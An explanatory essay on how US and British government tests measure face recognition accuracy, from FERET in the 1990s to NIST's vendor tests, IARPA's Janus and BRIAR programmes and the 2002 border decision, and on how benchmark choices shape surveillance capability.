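# Government testing of face recognition and what it teaches about measuring surveillance capability

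## What a face recognition test measures

Face recognition software compares images of faces to find out or check who someone is. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to match travellers to their passports, and police forces use it to identify people in photographs and crowds. The US government has run public tests of the technology since 1993. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, has run most of them. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) began in 2000 and is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see and publishes the error rates with the developers' names. Britain has since tested the systems its police use.

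Researchers, buyers, legislators, courts and campaigners all cite figures from face recognition tests, usually as a single percentage. But the same software can have several very different percentages, all of them accurate, depending on its task and how its owner has set it up.

### From two photographs to a score

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A detector finds the face in the image and usually straightens and crops it. A feature extractor, now a neural network, turns the crop into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then compares two templates and produces a single number, the similarity score. The output is a score because no two photographs of a face are identical. Light, expression, head position and camera noise all change the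 pixels, so the software can't test for an exact match as it would with a password.

Face recognition algorithms do not score similarity on a common scale. In a June 2026 talk, Patrick Grother of NIST illustrated this with pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. In Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), one supplier's recent algorithm gives the pair a score of 6803.72 and another's gives 0.4118, and both count as strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gives 2521, which is not a match on its own scale. A system reports a match when the score is above a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold, which Grother's slides describe as a way to implement a policy.

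The image under examination is called the probe. In verification, or 1:1 comparison, the software compares the probe with one other image to check whether both show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, or 1:N search, it compares the probe with a gallery, a database of N known faces, to find out who the person is. Identification is much harder because each face in the gallery is another chance for error. Apple puts the chance that a stranger's face will unlock a phone at about one in a million. If a 1:N system made errors at that rate for each comparison, a search of 12 million people would return about a dozen strangers.

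### Misses and false alarms

A 1:N system can fail to find someone who is in the gallery, or it can "find" someone who is not. The test reports give each failure its own rate:

- False negative identification rate (FNIR) = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person ÷ all searches for people in the gallery.
- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one match ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery.

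A search counts as finding the right person only if that person scores at or above the threshold and ranks high enough for somebody to look. The miss rate is calculated from searches for people who are in the gallery and the false alarm rate from searches for people who are not, so a test needs both kinds of probe. For their main trials in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) used mugshots of 154,549 people who had an earlier photograph in the gallery and 331,254 people who did not. They note that many academic benchmarks leave out the second group. Those benchmarks cannot measure how often the software would wrongly match someone who is not in the gallery.

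They also explain that they publish misses instead of hits because a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks trivial, even though the miss rate has doubled.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. An impossibly high threshold would prevent any matches, while with no threshold every search returns somebody. Between those extremes, reducing one error can greatly increase the other. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), an earlier NIST report, tested a Microsoft algorithm on a gallery of 12 million people. With no threshold, the algorithm failed to put the right person at the top of the list in 0.45% of searches. Raising the threshold until only one stranger in a thousand produced a match increased the miss rate to 15.8%, 35 times higher, with the same software, gallery and photographs.

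By early 2020 the best algorithms had reduced the first kind of figure to around 0.1% and the second to between 4% and 7%. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to eliminate at any threshold, because two photographs of one person taken many years apart can score low and photographs of twins can score very high. Grother and colleagues found that a search for one twin often returned the other even at strict settings. This happens regularly in a gallery of millions drawn from a country where about 3% of births are twins or triplets.

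### A list to read or an alert to act on

An investigator with a photograph from a robbery typically asks the software for a list of candidates, say the fifty most similar faces in the gallery, and a person reviews them. The threshold is effectively zero, so the software returns fifty names whether or not the robber is in the database, and the false positive rate is 100%. The relevant measure is how often the list includes the right face. Only the reviewer and the police work that follows can prevent the wrong person from being named, and reviewers make mistakes too.

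That protection does fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken matches in the United States up to March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in surveillance footage was not pregnant.

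An alert system, by contrast, returns a candidate only when a score clears the threshold, and most searches should return none. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that looks for fraud among 10,000 applications a day and has staff to review ten cases an hour. Around the clock that is 240 reviews a day, so the office might set its threshold for a false positive identification rate of 2.4%, the rate its reviewers can handle. They put watchlist surveillance at the strict end of the range of thresholds, since it involves a great many searches, few true matches and little labour to check the results.

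Police use both arrangements. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and produces alerts. Retrospective face recognition searches for matches to a stored image after the event and usually produces a list. The distinction is not strict. In the retrospective searches that the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, has tested, the operator can set both a maximum number of candidates and a threshold. Live alerts, in turn, may be reviewed before anyone acts on them. London's Metropolitan Police states in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers review every alert.

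### Stored images and real streets

NIST's evaluation is a technology test, which means it tests software on stored images. The term goes back to *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*, by four NIST researchers (Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues, 2000). They distinguished it from an operational test, which measures a whole system at work in a particular place, with its cameras and users. Between the two they placed a scenario test, which uses a mock-up of a typical use, such as the door to a secure room. They also insisted on sequestered data, which are test images that developers never see. A test on familiar images mostly measures how well a developer has tuned the software to them.

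Fixed images make a technology test repeatable. NIST tests every algorithm on the same probes and can run a new algorithm on an old test years later. But such a test leaves out much of a real system. The 2020 evaluation did not cover border gates, human reviewers or faces in video, and its main images were mugshots from police custody, mostly of good quality and taken with an attendant present. Grother answers the question of how accurate face recognition is with a list of conditions. He says a search will succeed if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the person is in the database, the photograph there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within limits. The National Academies likewise want any accuracy figure to come with an account of how the photographs were taken.

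An operational test reflects the effects of the cameras, the weather and the crowd, but Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, warn that its results generally do not repeat and that it is hard to establish who was really in front of the sensor. The second problem is severe for a watchlist. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, so the miss rate stays unknown unless the testers put volunteers on the list and send them through the crowd. The Metropolitan Police's public log of live deployments in London, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records true alerts, false alerts, arrests and an estimate of the faces seen, but has no column for misses.

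### A watchlist worked through

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on a watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 20, which gives 18 true alerts. The other 99,980 people are not on the watchlist, and the number of false alerts they trigger depends on the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

| | FPIR of 0.1% | FPIR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 10 |
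| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 64% |

Even at an FPIR of 0.1%, about 85 in every 100 alerts flag the wrong person, because the crowd holds 5,000 times as many strangers as wanted people. If p is the share of the crowd on the watchlist, the share of alerts that are correct is p(1 − FNIR) ÷ [p(1 − FNIR) + (1 − p)FPIR]. If the crowd held two wanted people instead of 20, the better system's share of correct alerts would also fall to 15%.

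This arithmetic explains part of a well-known dispute. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of over 100 face datasets, sees a contradiction between the 0.2% failure rate that NIST reported in 2018 and a finding that 81% of the people flagged by London's police system were the wrong people. Some of the gap is surely real, since a street camera takes worse pictures than a custody suite. But the 0.2% is a share of searches for people in the gallery, while the 81% is a share of alerts. Slightly more than 81% of alerts from the invented system with an FPIR of 0.1% would be wrong, even though it was performing exactly to specification.

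Deployments show how much a false alert rate depends on the choice of denominator. In Cricklewood, north-west London, on 3 August 2026, cameras captured about 3,500 faces and the system raised six alerts, one of them false. Police recorded a false alert rate of 0.028%, which is correct as a share of faces, but as a share of alerts the rate was one in six.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces scanned. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a pilot and got one false alert and no correct ones, which is also a rate of 0.0003%. But the only alert at the stations was false, whereas South West Londoner puts the Metropolitan Police's false alerts in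 2025 at 0.56%, evidently as a share of all alerts. We can't tell from these counts whether far fewer wanted people passed through the stations or the cameras there missed them.

### Accuracy as safeguard and as capability

The tenfold improvement in the invented example spares about 90 people a wrongful stop, and that gain is the usual reason for wanting more accurate systems. It also saves police time. If each false alert takes up ten minutes of an officer's time, the first system wastes almost 17 hours and the second under two. Alternatively, the force could accept the same hundred false alerts as before and scan a million people. The time needed to check alerts limits how many people the force can scan, and a lower FPIR raises that limit. FPIR therefore measures both how safe an innocent passer-by is and how much officer time it takes to scan a whole city. By the police's own count, London's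 street cameras already run at an FPIR about thirty times lower than the better column of the table.

Woodrow Hartzog, a professor who supported San Francisco's ban on face recognition, told Northeastern University that it is "bad when it's inaccurate, but even worse when it's accurate". Project Ploughshares, in *The “Plutonium of AI”*, adds that better tools could bring still closer scrutiny to communities that the police already watch heavily. The Metropolitan Police, by contrast, see low error rates as a point in the technology's favour, citing more than 2,100 arrests and almost nobody troubled by mistake. The two sides could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether scanning people who have done nothing wrong is itself a harm, which error rates don't measure. The National Academies separate concerns about software that performs badly from concerns about the misuse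 of software that performs well, and expect better technology to help only with the first.

A power-relevant capability is something a technology can do that would help whoever holds it to watch, control or coerce others. This is narrower than accuracy in general, since a phone that recognises its owner more reliably gives nobody much power over anyone else. The most relevant measure is the FNIR at a very low FPIR when a large gallery is searched with pictures for which the subject did not pose. Performance on such searches has clearly improved. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with later snapshots. In the 2026 edition of this demonstration, a photograph showing him in full profile was among those that returned his portrait first, with a high score. Such a capability gives someone power only if they also have cameras, a gallery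 and the authority to act on an alert, none of which a technology test measures.

### What a published score can do

A shared test can affect research by showing developers how they compare and drawing effort towards the task it sets. Raji and Fried found that this task tends to reflect the interests of whoever funds the dataset. The National Academies credit NIST's evaluation with driving advances as well as assessing them, but it is unclear how much of the progress NIST caused. Between 2013 and 2018 the best miss rate on one NIST test fell by a factor of 20. That gain came from deep neural networks, and the National Academies trace their arrival in the field to Facebook researchers who worked with social media photographs and published benchmarks.

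The tests' most visible effect is on purchasing. NIST endorses no product, and Grother states in his slides that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement. Vendors still advertise their rankings, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August. In 2018, Grother and his NIST colleagues also suggested that prospective users check whether their installed software predated the new algorithms and ask suppliers for the latest version.

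Scores can also help to win legal or political permission. When the Metropolitan Police defended live face recognition after winning a court challenge in 2026, they cited their own operational count of 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year. An independent test score can serve the same purpose and will probably carry more weight with a legislature.

Finally, a measurement can act as a warning, as NIST's 2019 report on differences by race, sex and age did. When US regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, they cited higher false positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. A warning has worked if somebody stops, delays or narrows a use because of it. The same publication can also serve as an advertisement. In its 2018 report, NIST stated that some developers' algorithms should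 not be deployed, and the same results showed buyers which algorithms were best.

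## Tests built to create the technology: FERET, the Grand Challenge, Janus and BRIAR

The first US government tests of face recognition were part of a programme to create the technology. In September 1993 the Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office started the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme and ran it through the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, the programme had cost more than $6.5 million when it ended in 1998. The money paid for research contracts, a large set of photographs and a series of tests. P. Jonathon Phillips of the Army Research Laboratory ran the technical side and later managed NIST's tests.

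The sponsor's interest came from the War on Drugs. Tucker (2022), in *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure*, argues that by the late 1980s the growing movement of goods and people had overburdened checks in which a person studied each face. The drug war then provided the justification for automating these checks.

*FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) lists the uses the programme's managers wanted: searching mug books with surveillance photographs or witness sketches, controlling access to buildings, watching airports and borders for particular people, and logging each appearance of a person in surveillance video. It also lists some civilian uses, such as cash machines and checks for people with several driving licences. The programme concentrated on two tasks. One was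 an electronic mug book, which would show an officer the 20 or so people in the gallery who most resembled a suspect. The other was picking a few wanted people out of a stream of strangers, for instance at an airport. Police now use retrospective and live face recognition for much the same purposes.

In 1993 nobody could tell how close the field was to doing either. Papers routinely reported more than 95% correct recognition, but usually on fewer than 50 people and on the researchers' own photographs. MIT had one of the few large collections, but all of its roughly 7,500 images showed faces looking straight ahead under controlled light, with the eyes in a fixed position.

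FERET's organisers therefore made their own collection. Between August 1993 and July 1996, a team directed by Harry Wechsler at George Mason University held 15 photography sessions and took 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The volunteers signed release forms and were photographed from several angles, including two frontal shots with different expressions. Some came back months or years later, and these repeat sittings proved the most useful part of the collection. The organisers gave researchers 503 of the 1,564 sets of images and kept the rest back for testing.

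Some people questioned the mix of ages, races and sexes in the photographs. Phillips and his co-authors answered that at this stage the key issue was how algorithms performed on a large number of individuals, and they published no separate scores by race or sex.

### The first exams

For the first test, in August 1994, a government representative travelled to each laboratory with data tapes, stayed while the software processed them, and took the results and the tapes away. The images carried random numbers so that nobody could match them by file name. The main trial had a gallery of 317 people. A smaller trial simulated a search for terrorists at a port of entry, with 25 people in the gallery and, among the probes, 204 photographs of people who were not in it.

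The testers returned with larger galleries in March 1995, September 1996 and March 1997. The easiest task was to match two frontal photographs from the same sitting. Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998), in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms*, give the best results for fully automatic software:

| Test | People in gallery | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 317 | 78% |
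| March 1995 | 831 | 93% |
| September 1996 | 1,196 | 87% |
| March 1997 | 1,196 | 95% |

Investigators rarely have two photographs taken minutes apart, and scores fell sharply when the photographs came from different days. In March 1995 the algorithm from the University of Southern California (USC) put the right person first in about 57% of these searches, and MIT's in 39%. Small changes in the pictures also lowered scores. In 1994 the testers accidentally included 180 images in which the face filled much less of the frame than specified, and those images lowered the MIT and USC scores by 8 to 9%.

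FERET's managers used the 1994 results to decide what the laboratories would do next. They chose to concentrate on larger galleries, because many users had databases of more than 10,000 people, and on photographs taken on different days, because every application had to handle them. The software also did badly when the head was turned, but the managers put that problem off to avoid spreading the research too thinly. Both the turned head and the gap between photographs stood in the way of surveillance, because a street camera will often catch a wanted person at an awkward angle and years after the gallery photograph. The managers kept three of the five funded groups on to develop algorithms, partly because of their scores.

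Partly because of the March 1995 results, the programme went ahead with real-time demonstration systems. These were meant to gather performance figures over weeks or months and to show potential users what the technology could do.

### The common task method

FERET followed a pattern that DARPA had used in speech and language research since 1987. According to Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), DARPA devised it to get past roadblocks in machine translation and speech recognition. The agency defined a "common task" by a numerical score and shared training data, and researchers competed openly to do it best. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* uses Liberman's name for this method, the common task framework, and calls it the "crucial but unappreciated methodology" behind the success of predictive modelling.

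The method works in a cycle, and FERET went through all of it. The sponsor starts by choosing a problem and a way to score it. In the mug book trials, the score was the share of probes for which the right person ranked first, or within a set number of top names. When everyone uses the same score on the same images, researchers can compare their results directly. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that DARPA sought more rigour through shared objectives, data and evaluation methods.

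The sponsor then gives every team the same data. Few laboratories could afford to photograph a thousand people over three years, so a newcomer with a good idea would otherwise lack the photographs to develop it. More than 100 groups outside the programme received FERET's development images. Joseph Atick's laboratory at Rockefeller University, which had no FERET funding, asked to take the test in 1995. Its algorithm did about as well as those of MIT and USC on most tasks and much better on slightly turned heads.

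Testers withhold some of the data until the test so that nobody can tune software to the answers. According to the abstract of a talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS 2011), DARPA's common tasks originated in a wish to prevent fraud. The speaker thought their greatest effects may have been to lower barriers to entry and speed up communication between scientists.

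After the test, all the teams see how each approach performed on each kind of image. A group that fails on dim photographs learns that a rival's method works on them. The sponsor learns which groups deserve more money and what to put in the next test. That test must be neither too easy nor too hard, which Phillips and colleagues called the "three bears problem". If it leaves no room for improvement, researchers merely tune the algorithms they already have, and if every entry fails, the scores show little about what the algorithms can do.

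FERET's best evidence on how much testing speeds up research comes from photographs taken on different days. After the testers identified these as a weakness, both MIT and USC worked on them. MIT's score rose from 39% in March 1995 to 51% in September 1996, even though the gallery was larger and the probes were probably harder. USC's score hardly changed in two years. MIT had also received more training images after the 1995 test, so its gain can't be credited to the scoring alone, although supplying data is part of the method. With only two laboratories and no comparison group, this evidence is suggestive at best.

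The method also depends on reliable scores. Phillips and colleagues divided the September 1996 test into five smaller galleries of 200 people. One University of Maryland algorithm ranked third on one gallery and ninth on three others, so a sponsor who had looked at only one gallery could have funded the wrong team.

### Homework and an exam

NIST used the method again in May 2004, when it opened the Face Recognition Grand Challenge. The baseline was its 2002 vendor test, in which the leading systems failed to match 20% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1:1 comparison (the false reject rate). The threshold let one in every thousand pairs of strangers pass as the same person (the false accept rate). The Grand Challenge aimed for a false reject rate of 2% at the same false accept rate, on frontal photographs taken under controlled light.

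According to NIST's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge (FRGC)*, participants received 50,000 recordings, six set experiments, and baseline software for four of the experiments. The organisers saw three possible ways to reach the target. The first was to use larger photographs, with about 250 pixels between the eyes instead of the usual 40 to 60. The second was 3D scanning, since the shape of a face does not change with the light. The third was software that corrected a photograph for light and pose before comparing it with others.

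FRVT 2006 then independently tested whether anyone had reached the target. Phillips told Jackson, in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, that the challenge was "the homework" and the evaluation was "the exam." NIST ran the entries on photographs of people who had not appeared in the Challenge data.

Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009), in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, report the following best median false reject rates, all at a false accept rate of one in a thousand:

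| Images in the test | Best false reject rate |
|---|---|
| High-resolution photographs, controlled light (University of Notre Dame) | 0.8% |
| 3D scans (Notre Dame) | 1% |
| Small, compressed visa photographs (State Department) | 2.6% |
| Photographs in uncontrolled light (Notre Dame) | 11% |
| Photographs in uncontrolled light (Sandia National Laboratories) | 13% |

Four algorithms met the target on the Notre Dame photographs. Phillips said of setting a goal, handing out data and testing the results, "This is one paradigm that works." He could point to a false reject rate that had fallen from 79% for a method available in 1993 to 54% at the end of FERET, 20% in 2002 and about 1% in 2006.

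The figures for 1993 and 1997 in that series come from the same FERET photographs, but the later ones come from other collections, so they are harder to compare. The Notre Dame set was also unusually easy. It contained 336 people, 92% of them aged 18 to 29, and the two photographs in a pair were taken no more than eight months apart. The visa photographs allow a fairer comparison, because NIST had used the same ones in 2002. On those, better algorithms alone cut the false reject rate by a factor of 7.7. The rest of the twentyfold improvement came from better pictures. An agency with an archive of small, old photographs could expect a gain closer to 7.7, while one about to buy new cameras might get the full twentyfold improvement.

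The test also helped to settle whether to pursue three-dimensional scans or ordinary photographs. The scans did no better than good photographs, and the scanners cost more and took longer to capture a face. Atick, whose laboratory had entered the FERET test in 1995, told Route Fifty in *We can see clearly now* (2007) that software had become much better at projecting a flat image into three dimensions. "3-D cameras are a red herring," he said. The result mattered for surveillance because governments already held millions of flat photographs and would have had to build galleries of 3D scans from nothing.

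FRVT 2006 was also the first test in the series to compare software with people. Twenty-six students at the University of Texas at Dallas looked at 80 pairs of faces for two seconds each and rated how sure they were that both pictures showed the same person. At a false accept rate of 5%, six of the seven algorithms matched or beat them. News reports repeated NIST's finding that the best algorithms were more accurate than humans. But the students didn't know any of the people pictured, and people are far better at recognising faces they know. The researchers had also chosen pairs that about half of the algorithms got right, so the result doesn't show how people and software compare on faces in general.

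The test was meant to check the progress of research, but outsiders soon took the good 2006 results as a sign that face recognition was ready to use. Jeremy Grant, an analyst quoted in Government Executive's *Picture This* (2007), dismissed the old error rate of one in five as "a carnival trick, not a security solution". He and others thought the 2006 results showed that face recognition had become a legitimate security tool for government agencies and private companies.

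Phillips and colleagues call government evaluations and challenge problems "one key factor" in the fall in error rates since 1993. Phillips ran most of these programmes, so this is hardly a neutral judgement, but it is a modest one. NIST's own account of the Grand Challenge lists other causes already at work, including better computers and sensors, new techniques in computer vision and a growing interest in fielding the systems. The tests probably sped up the work, but they had a more visible effect on its direction.

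### Away from the studio

The Grand Challenge set its target for controlled light, and the software became excellent under those conditions. On the Notre Dame photographs, the best false reject rate was about 14 times higher in uncontrolled light, even though "uncontrolled" meant a volunteer facing the camera in a hallway, an atrium or outdoors. None of the experiments tested people walking past a camera without noticing it. The software also improved on pictures taken in uncontrolled light, because one of the six experiments covered them. The best false reject rate that any participant reported on that experiment in January 2005 was 24%, compared with 11% on unseen photographs in 2006.

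Later government projects came closer to that situation by adding one difficulty at a time. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* lists a Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge, which used still and video images; a set of problems called the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly; and a Point and Shoot challenge, which used pictures and video from cheap digital cameras.

NIST's Face in Video Evaluation, published in 2017, went further and used footage of people making no effort to be recognised. Some were looking at their phones, wearing hats or walking behind somebody taller. NIST tested algorithms from 16 commercial suppliers, and accuracy ranged from about 60% to more than 99%, depending on the footage and the algorithm. The range is more useful to a buyer than either extreme, because the same product could be nearly perfect at one doorway and poor at another.

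The largest push came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community. IARPA launched the Janus programme because it considered existing algorithms inadequate. According to the National Institute of Justice's *History of NIJ Support for Face Recognition Technology* (2020), Janus focused on "unconstrained" images, meaning pictures taken in the full range of real conditions. Odd angles, bad light and partly hidden faces were the main task in Janus, whereas turned heads had been a side problem in the first FERET tests.

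Janus needed pictures that people had not posed for. From 2015 to 2017 NIST ran an open challenge on three successive versions of the Janus benchmark. Raji and Fried record that it grew to 138,000 face images, 11,000 videos and 10,000 images that contained no face. The 3,531 people in it were celebrities and internet personalities, and the pictures came from the web. The organisers left out anyone who appeared in the popular public datasets of the time, so that software could not do well merely because it had trained on the same faces. FERET's photographers had asked each volunteer to sign a form, which is much harder to do when people have not posed for the collection.

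Janus aimed at a power-relevant capability: identifying people who never agreed to a photograph and don't know that anyone is looking for them. It is hard to say how much Janus contributed to that ability. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, reproduces a list by the computer scientist Anil Jain of seven developments behind the rapid progress of the 2010s. Three of them are Janus, the NIST vendor test and government research money. The other four are the billions of photographs that people put online, cheap online workers to label them, deep neural networks and faster graphics processors. Companies had strong commercial reasons to pursue all four. Without Janus, software for unposed photographs would probably still have arrived, perhaps later and perhaps with less attention to the images that intelligence analysts care about.

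Recognition at long range is a better example of something governments wanted more than the market did, because consumer uses such as unlocking a phone or sorting holiday pictures rarely need it. In a project that the National Institute of Justice funded in 2006, researchers at USC recognised faces from video at 3 to 9 metres. By 2020 the institute put the effective range at 300 metres or more in favourable conditions.

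IARPA's next programme, BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), extended it again. It aims to recognise people at up to 1,000 metres and from steep angles, such as the view from a tower or a drone. At such distances moving air distorts the picture and the face may cover only a few pixels, so researchers combine facial features with body shape and gait. No website could supply suitable training images, so BRIAR began by paying for new ones, as FERET had thirty years earlier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected them with surveillance cameras, specialised long-range cameras and drones. By early 2023 it had more than 350,000 still images and 1,300 hours of video showing about 1,000 people.

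The choice of test conditions is therefore also a choice about what to build. A benchmark of studio portraits mainly rewards software for passport gates and visa files, while a benchmark of drone footage rewards software for watching people from the air. The influence is partial, because a better algorithm for one kind of picture often helps with others, and the neural networks of the 2010s improved results on nearly every kind at once. But images taken in difficult conditions are expensive to collect. Where only a government agency will collect them, its decision to set the test may determine whether the capability appears within a few years.

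### The tattoo challenge

NIST has used the same method for marks other than faces. In 2015 it ran a tattoo recognition challenge sponsored by the FBI and gave participating universities and companies about 15,000 images, many of them of prisoners and people under arrest. NIST presented the work as a way to measure software that could help police to identify suspects and victims. Participants could try five tasks:

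- deciding whether an image contained a tattoo
- matching photographs of the same tattoo taken at different times
- finding a whole tattoo from a picture of part of it
- matching a tattoo to a sketch or another kind of image
- finding similar tattoos on different people

The best entries succeeded more than 90% of the time on the first three tasks and did badly on the last two. Under the common task method, researchers can use a bad result on a published task to decide where to work next.

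The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2016 that the prisoners had not consented and that the researchers had sought ethical approval for the project only after starting it. It also objected to the project's purpose. Tattoos often express religious or political beliefs, so software that groups people by similar tattoos could help police infer what they believe and whom they associate with.

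The last of these objections applies most strongly to one of the five tasks, finding similar tattoos on different people, because it links strangers through a shared symbol, which might be a gang sign or a crucifix. Matching two photographs of one person's tattoo is a form of identification, much like matching two photographs of a face. An agency could have tested this kind of matching without testing the search for similar tattoos, but the challenge included both, with shared images and a score for each.

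## The 2002 test and the choice of fingerprints at the US border

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress wanted the identity of foreign visitors confirmed with biometrics, meaning physical traits such as faces and fingerprints. NIST tested both, and face recognition did worse. US-VISIT, the entry system that opened in January 2004, searched its records by fingerprint. The poor score seems to have kept automated face searches away from the border for some years, but the documents only partly support this.

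### The first test of products

FERET had tested laboratory prototypes, but by 2000 dozens of face recognition systems were on sale, and government agencies kept asking the Pentagon's counterdrug office what they could do. So in May and June of that year the office ran FRVT 2000, the first test of commercial products. Vendors compared 13,872 images with one another, making more than 192 million comparisons. In a smaller trial, they set up whole systems with cameras and lights they had chosen, and volunteers used the systems as if to enter a secure building.

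The test's second aim, according to Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001) in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000*, was to teach vendors and would-be customers that the outstanding accuracy figures they were quoting were "virtually useless" without details of the tests behind them. In the organisers' own test, the best verification rate, which is the share of genuine claims of identity that a system accepts, was only 80% at a false accept rate of 1%.

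### A job from Congress

A section of the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, reproduced in OpenJurist's *8 USC 1379*, required the Attorney General and the Secretary of State to work through NIST to develop and certify a technology standard for confirming the identity of visa applicants and arriving visa holders. The Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act of 2002 then required the entry system to use that standard and every port of entry to have equipment for comparing biometrics by 26 October 2004. Congress had therefore decided before NIST ran its 2002 test that the border would use biometrics, but had left open which ones.

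In its advice to Congress, NIST (2002) considered only established technologies for which it could get real images of at least 100,000 people. Fingerprints qualified, and so did faces, because the State Department had kept digital photographs of some 6.1 million people who had applied for visas in Mexico. Iris scanning looked about as accurate as fingerprints in small trials, but nobody had a large enough collection of iris images, so NIST left it for later.

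### What FRVT 2002 found

NIST and its partners announced the new test in April 2002 and ran it that July and August at a naval base in Dahlgren, Virginia. Ten companies took part, eight of them in the main trial. The main trial used 121,589 of the visa photographs, showing 37,437 people, with at least three pictures of each. The companies had not seen the images. They brought their own computers and had 11 days to make about 15 billion comparisons.

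On these photographs, the best systems verified 90% of genuine claims at a false accept rate of 1%, with half the error rate of 2000. The weakest of the eight verified 34%. Ordinary changes in indoor lighting made little difference to the best systems, but daylight made them much less accurate. In a smaller set of pictures, the best verification rate was 95% when both photographs were taken indoors and 54% when one was taken outdoors, even if they were taken on the same day.

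The test was also the first to measure how accuracy changes as the gallery grows. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) gives these results for the best system, with watchlist results at an FPIR of 1%.

| Task | People in gallery | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: right person ranked first | 800 | 85% |
| | 1,600 | 83% |
| | 37,437 | 73% |
| Watchlist: right person ranked first and above the threshold | 25 | 77% |
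| | 300 | 69% |
| | 3,000 | 56% |

Each time the gallery doubled in size, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by two to three percentage points. If that trend had continued, the best system would have ranked the right person first in only 50% to 60% of searches of the State Department's full archive. Nobody knew whether it would. A simple model that treats a search of N people as N separate verifications predicted a much steeper fall than the testers saw.

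Accuracy also fell by about five percentage points for each year between the two photographs, a problem for any visa that stays valid for several years. But the testers found a promising way to handle turned heads, which the FERET entries had failed to recognize. They used a three-dimensional model to redraw each sideways face as if it were looking at the camera. One company's identification rate on a gallery of 87 people rose from 26% to 84%, although its software had never been given such images before.

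The testers also broke the scores down by sex and age, which no earlier test in the series had done. The leading systems identified men more often than women, by six to nine points. They identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42. The gap between the sexes appeared in all eight systems and narrowed with age. Phillips and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that women's appearance might vary more from day to day. They could not study race properly because nearly everyone in the photographs was Mexican, though the 629 people born in China seemed easier to recognise. They advised agencies not to install any system until they had measured it on the people who would use it.

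NIST announced "significant advances" in its March 2003 press release. Phillips had promised in Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) that the test would not produce a buyer's guide, and the published report repeats the point. Route Fifty nevertheless reported in *NIST rates facial recognition systems* (2003) that NIST had identified three companies' software as the most reliable.

### The advice to Congress

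NIST had already used the results in November 2002, when it wrote its advice on visas. It compared the best face system with a single index finger:

| Task | Best face system | One index finger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, false accept rate of 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Identification among 1,000 people | 83% | 93% |
| Identification among 10,000 people | 77% | 90% |

NIST concluded from these figures that face recognition was viable for verification and for watchlists "but not for large-scale identification". It recommended taking ten fingerprints from each visa applicant for background searches, and using two fingerprints and a photograph to check the applicant's identity on arrival.

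The warning was narrow, and NIST kept the photograph partly because about 2% of people have fingerprints too worn to match, and partly because intelligence agencies often have only a picture of the people they are looking for. Approving watchlists at a border was not unreasonable either. US-VISIT expected about 118,000 visitors a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% would have produced roughly 1,180 false alarms a day, while officers were already sending some 22,350 people a day for a second inspection. Misses were the larger problem, because with a list of 3,000 names the best system would have let 44% of the wanted people through, even with pictures as good as the visa photographs.

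NIST's preference for a combined system may not have come from the 2002 test. Its slides from the same month, *Standards for Certifying Biometric Accuracy*, already suggested pairing fingerprints with a face image, while noting that the FRVT 2002 results "have yet to be considered". NIST did have the 80% figure from 2000, so earlier measurement may still have shaped its view.

### How US-VISIT came to use fingerprints

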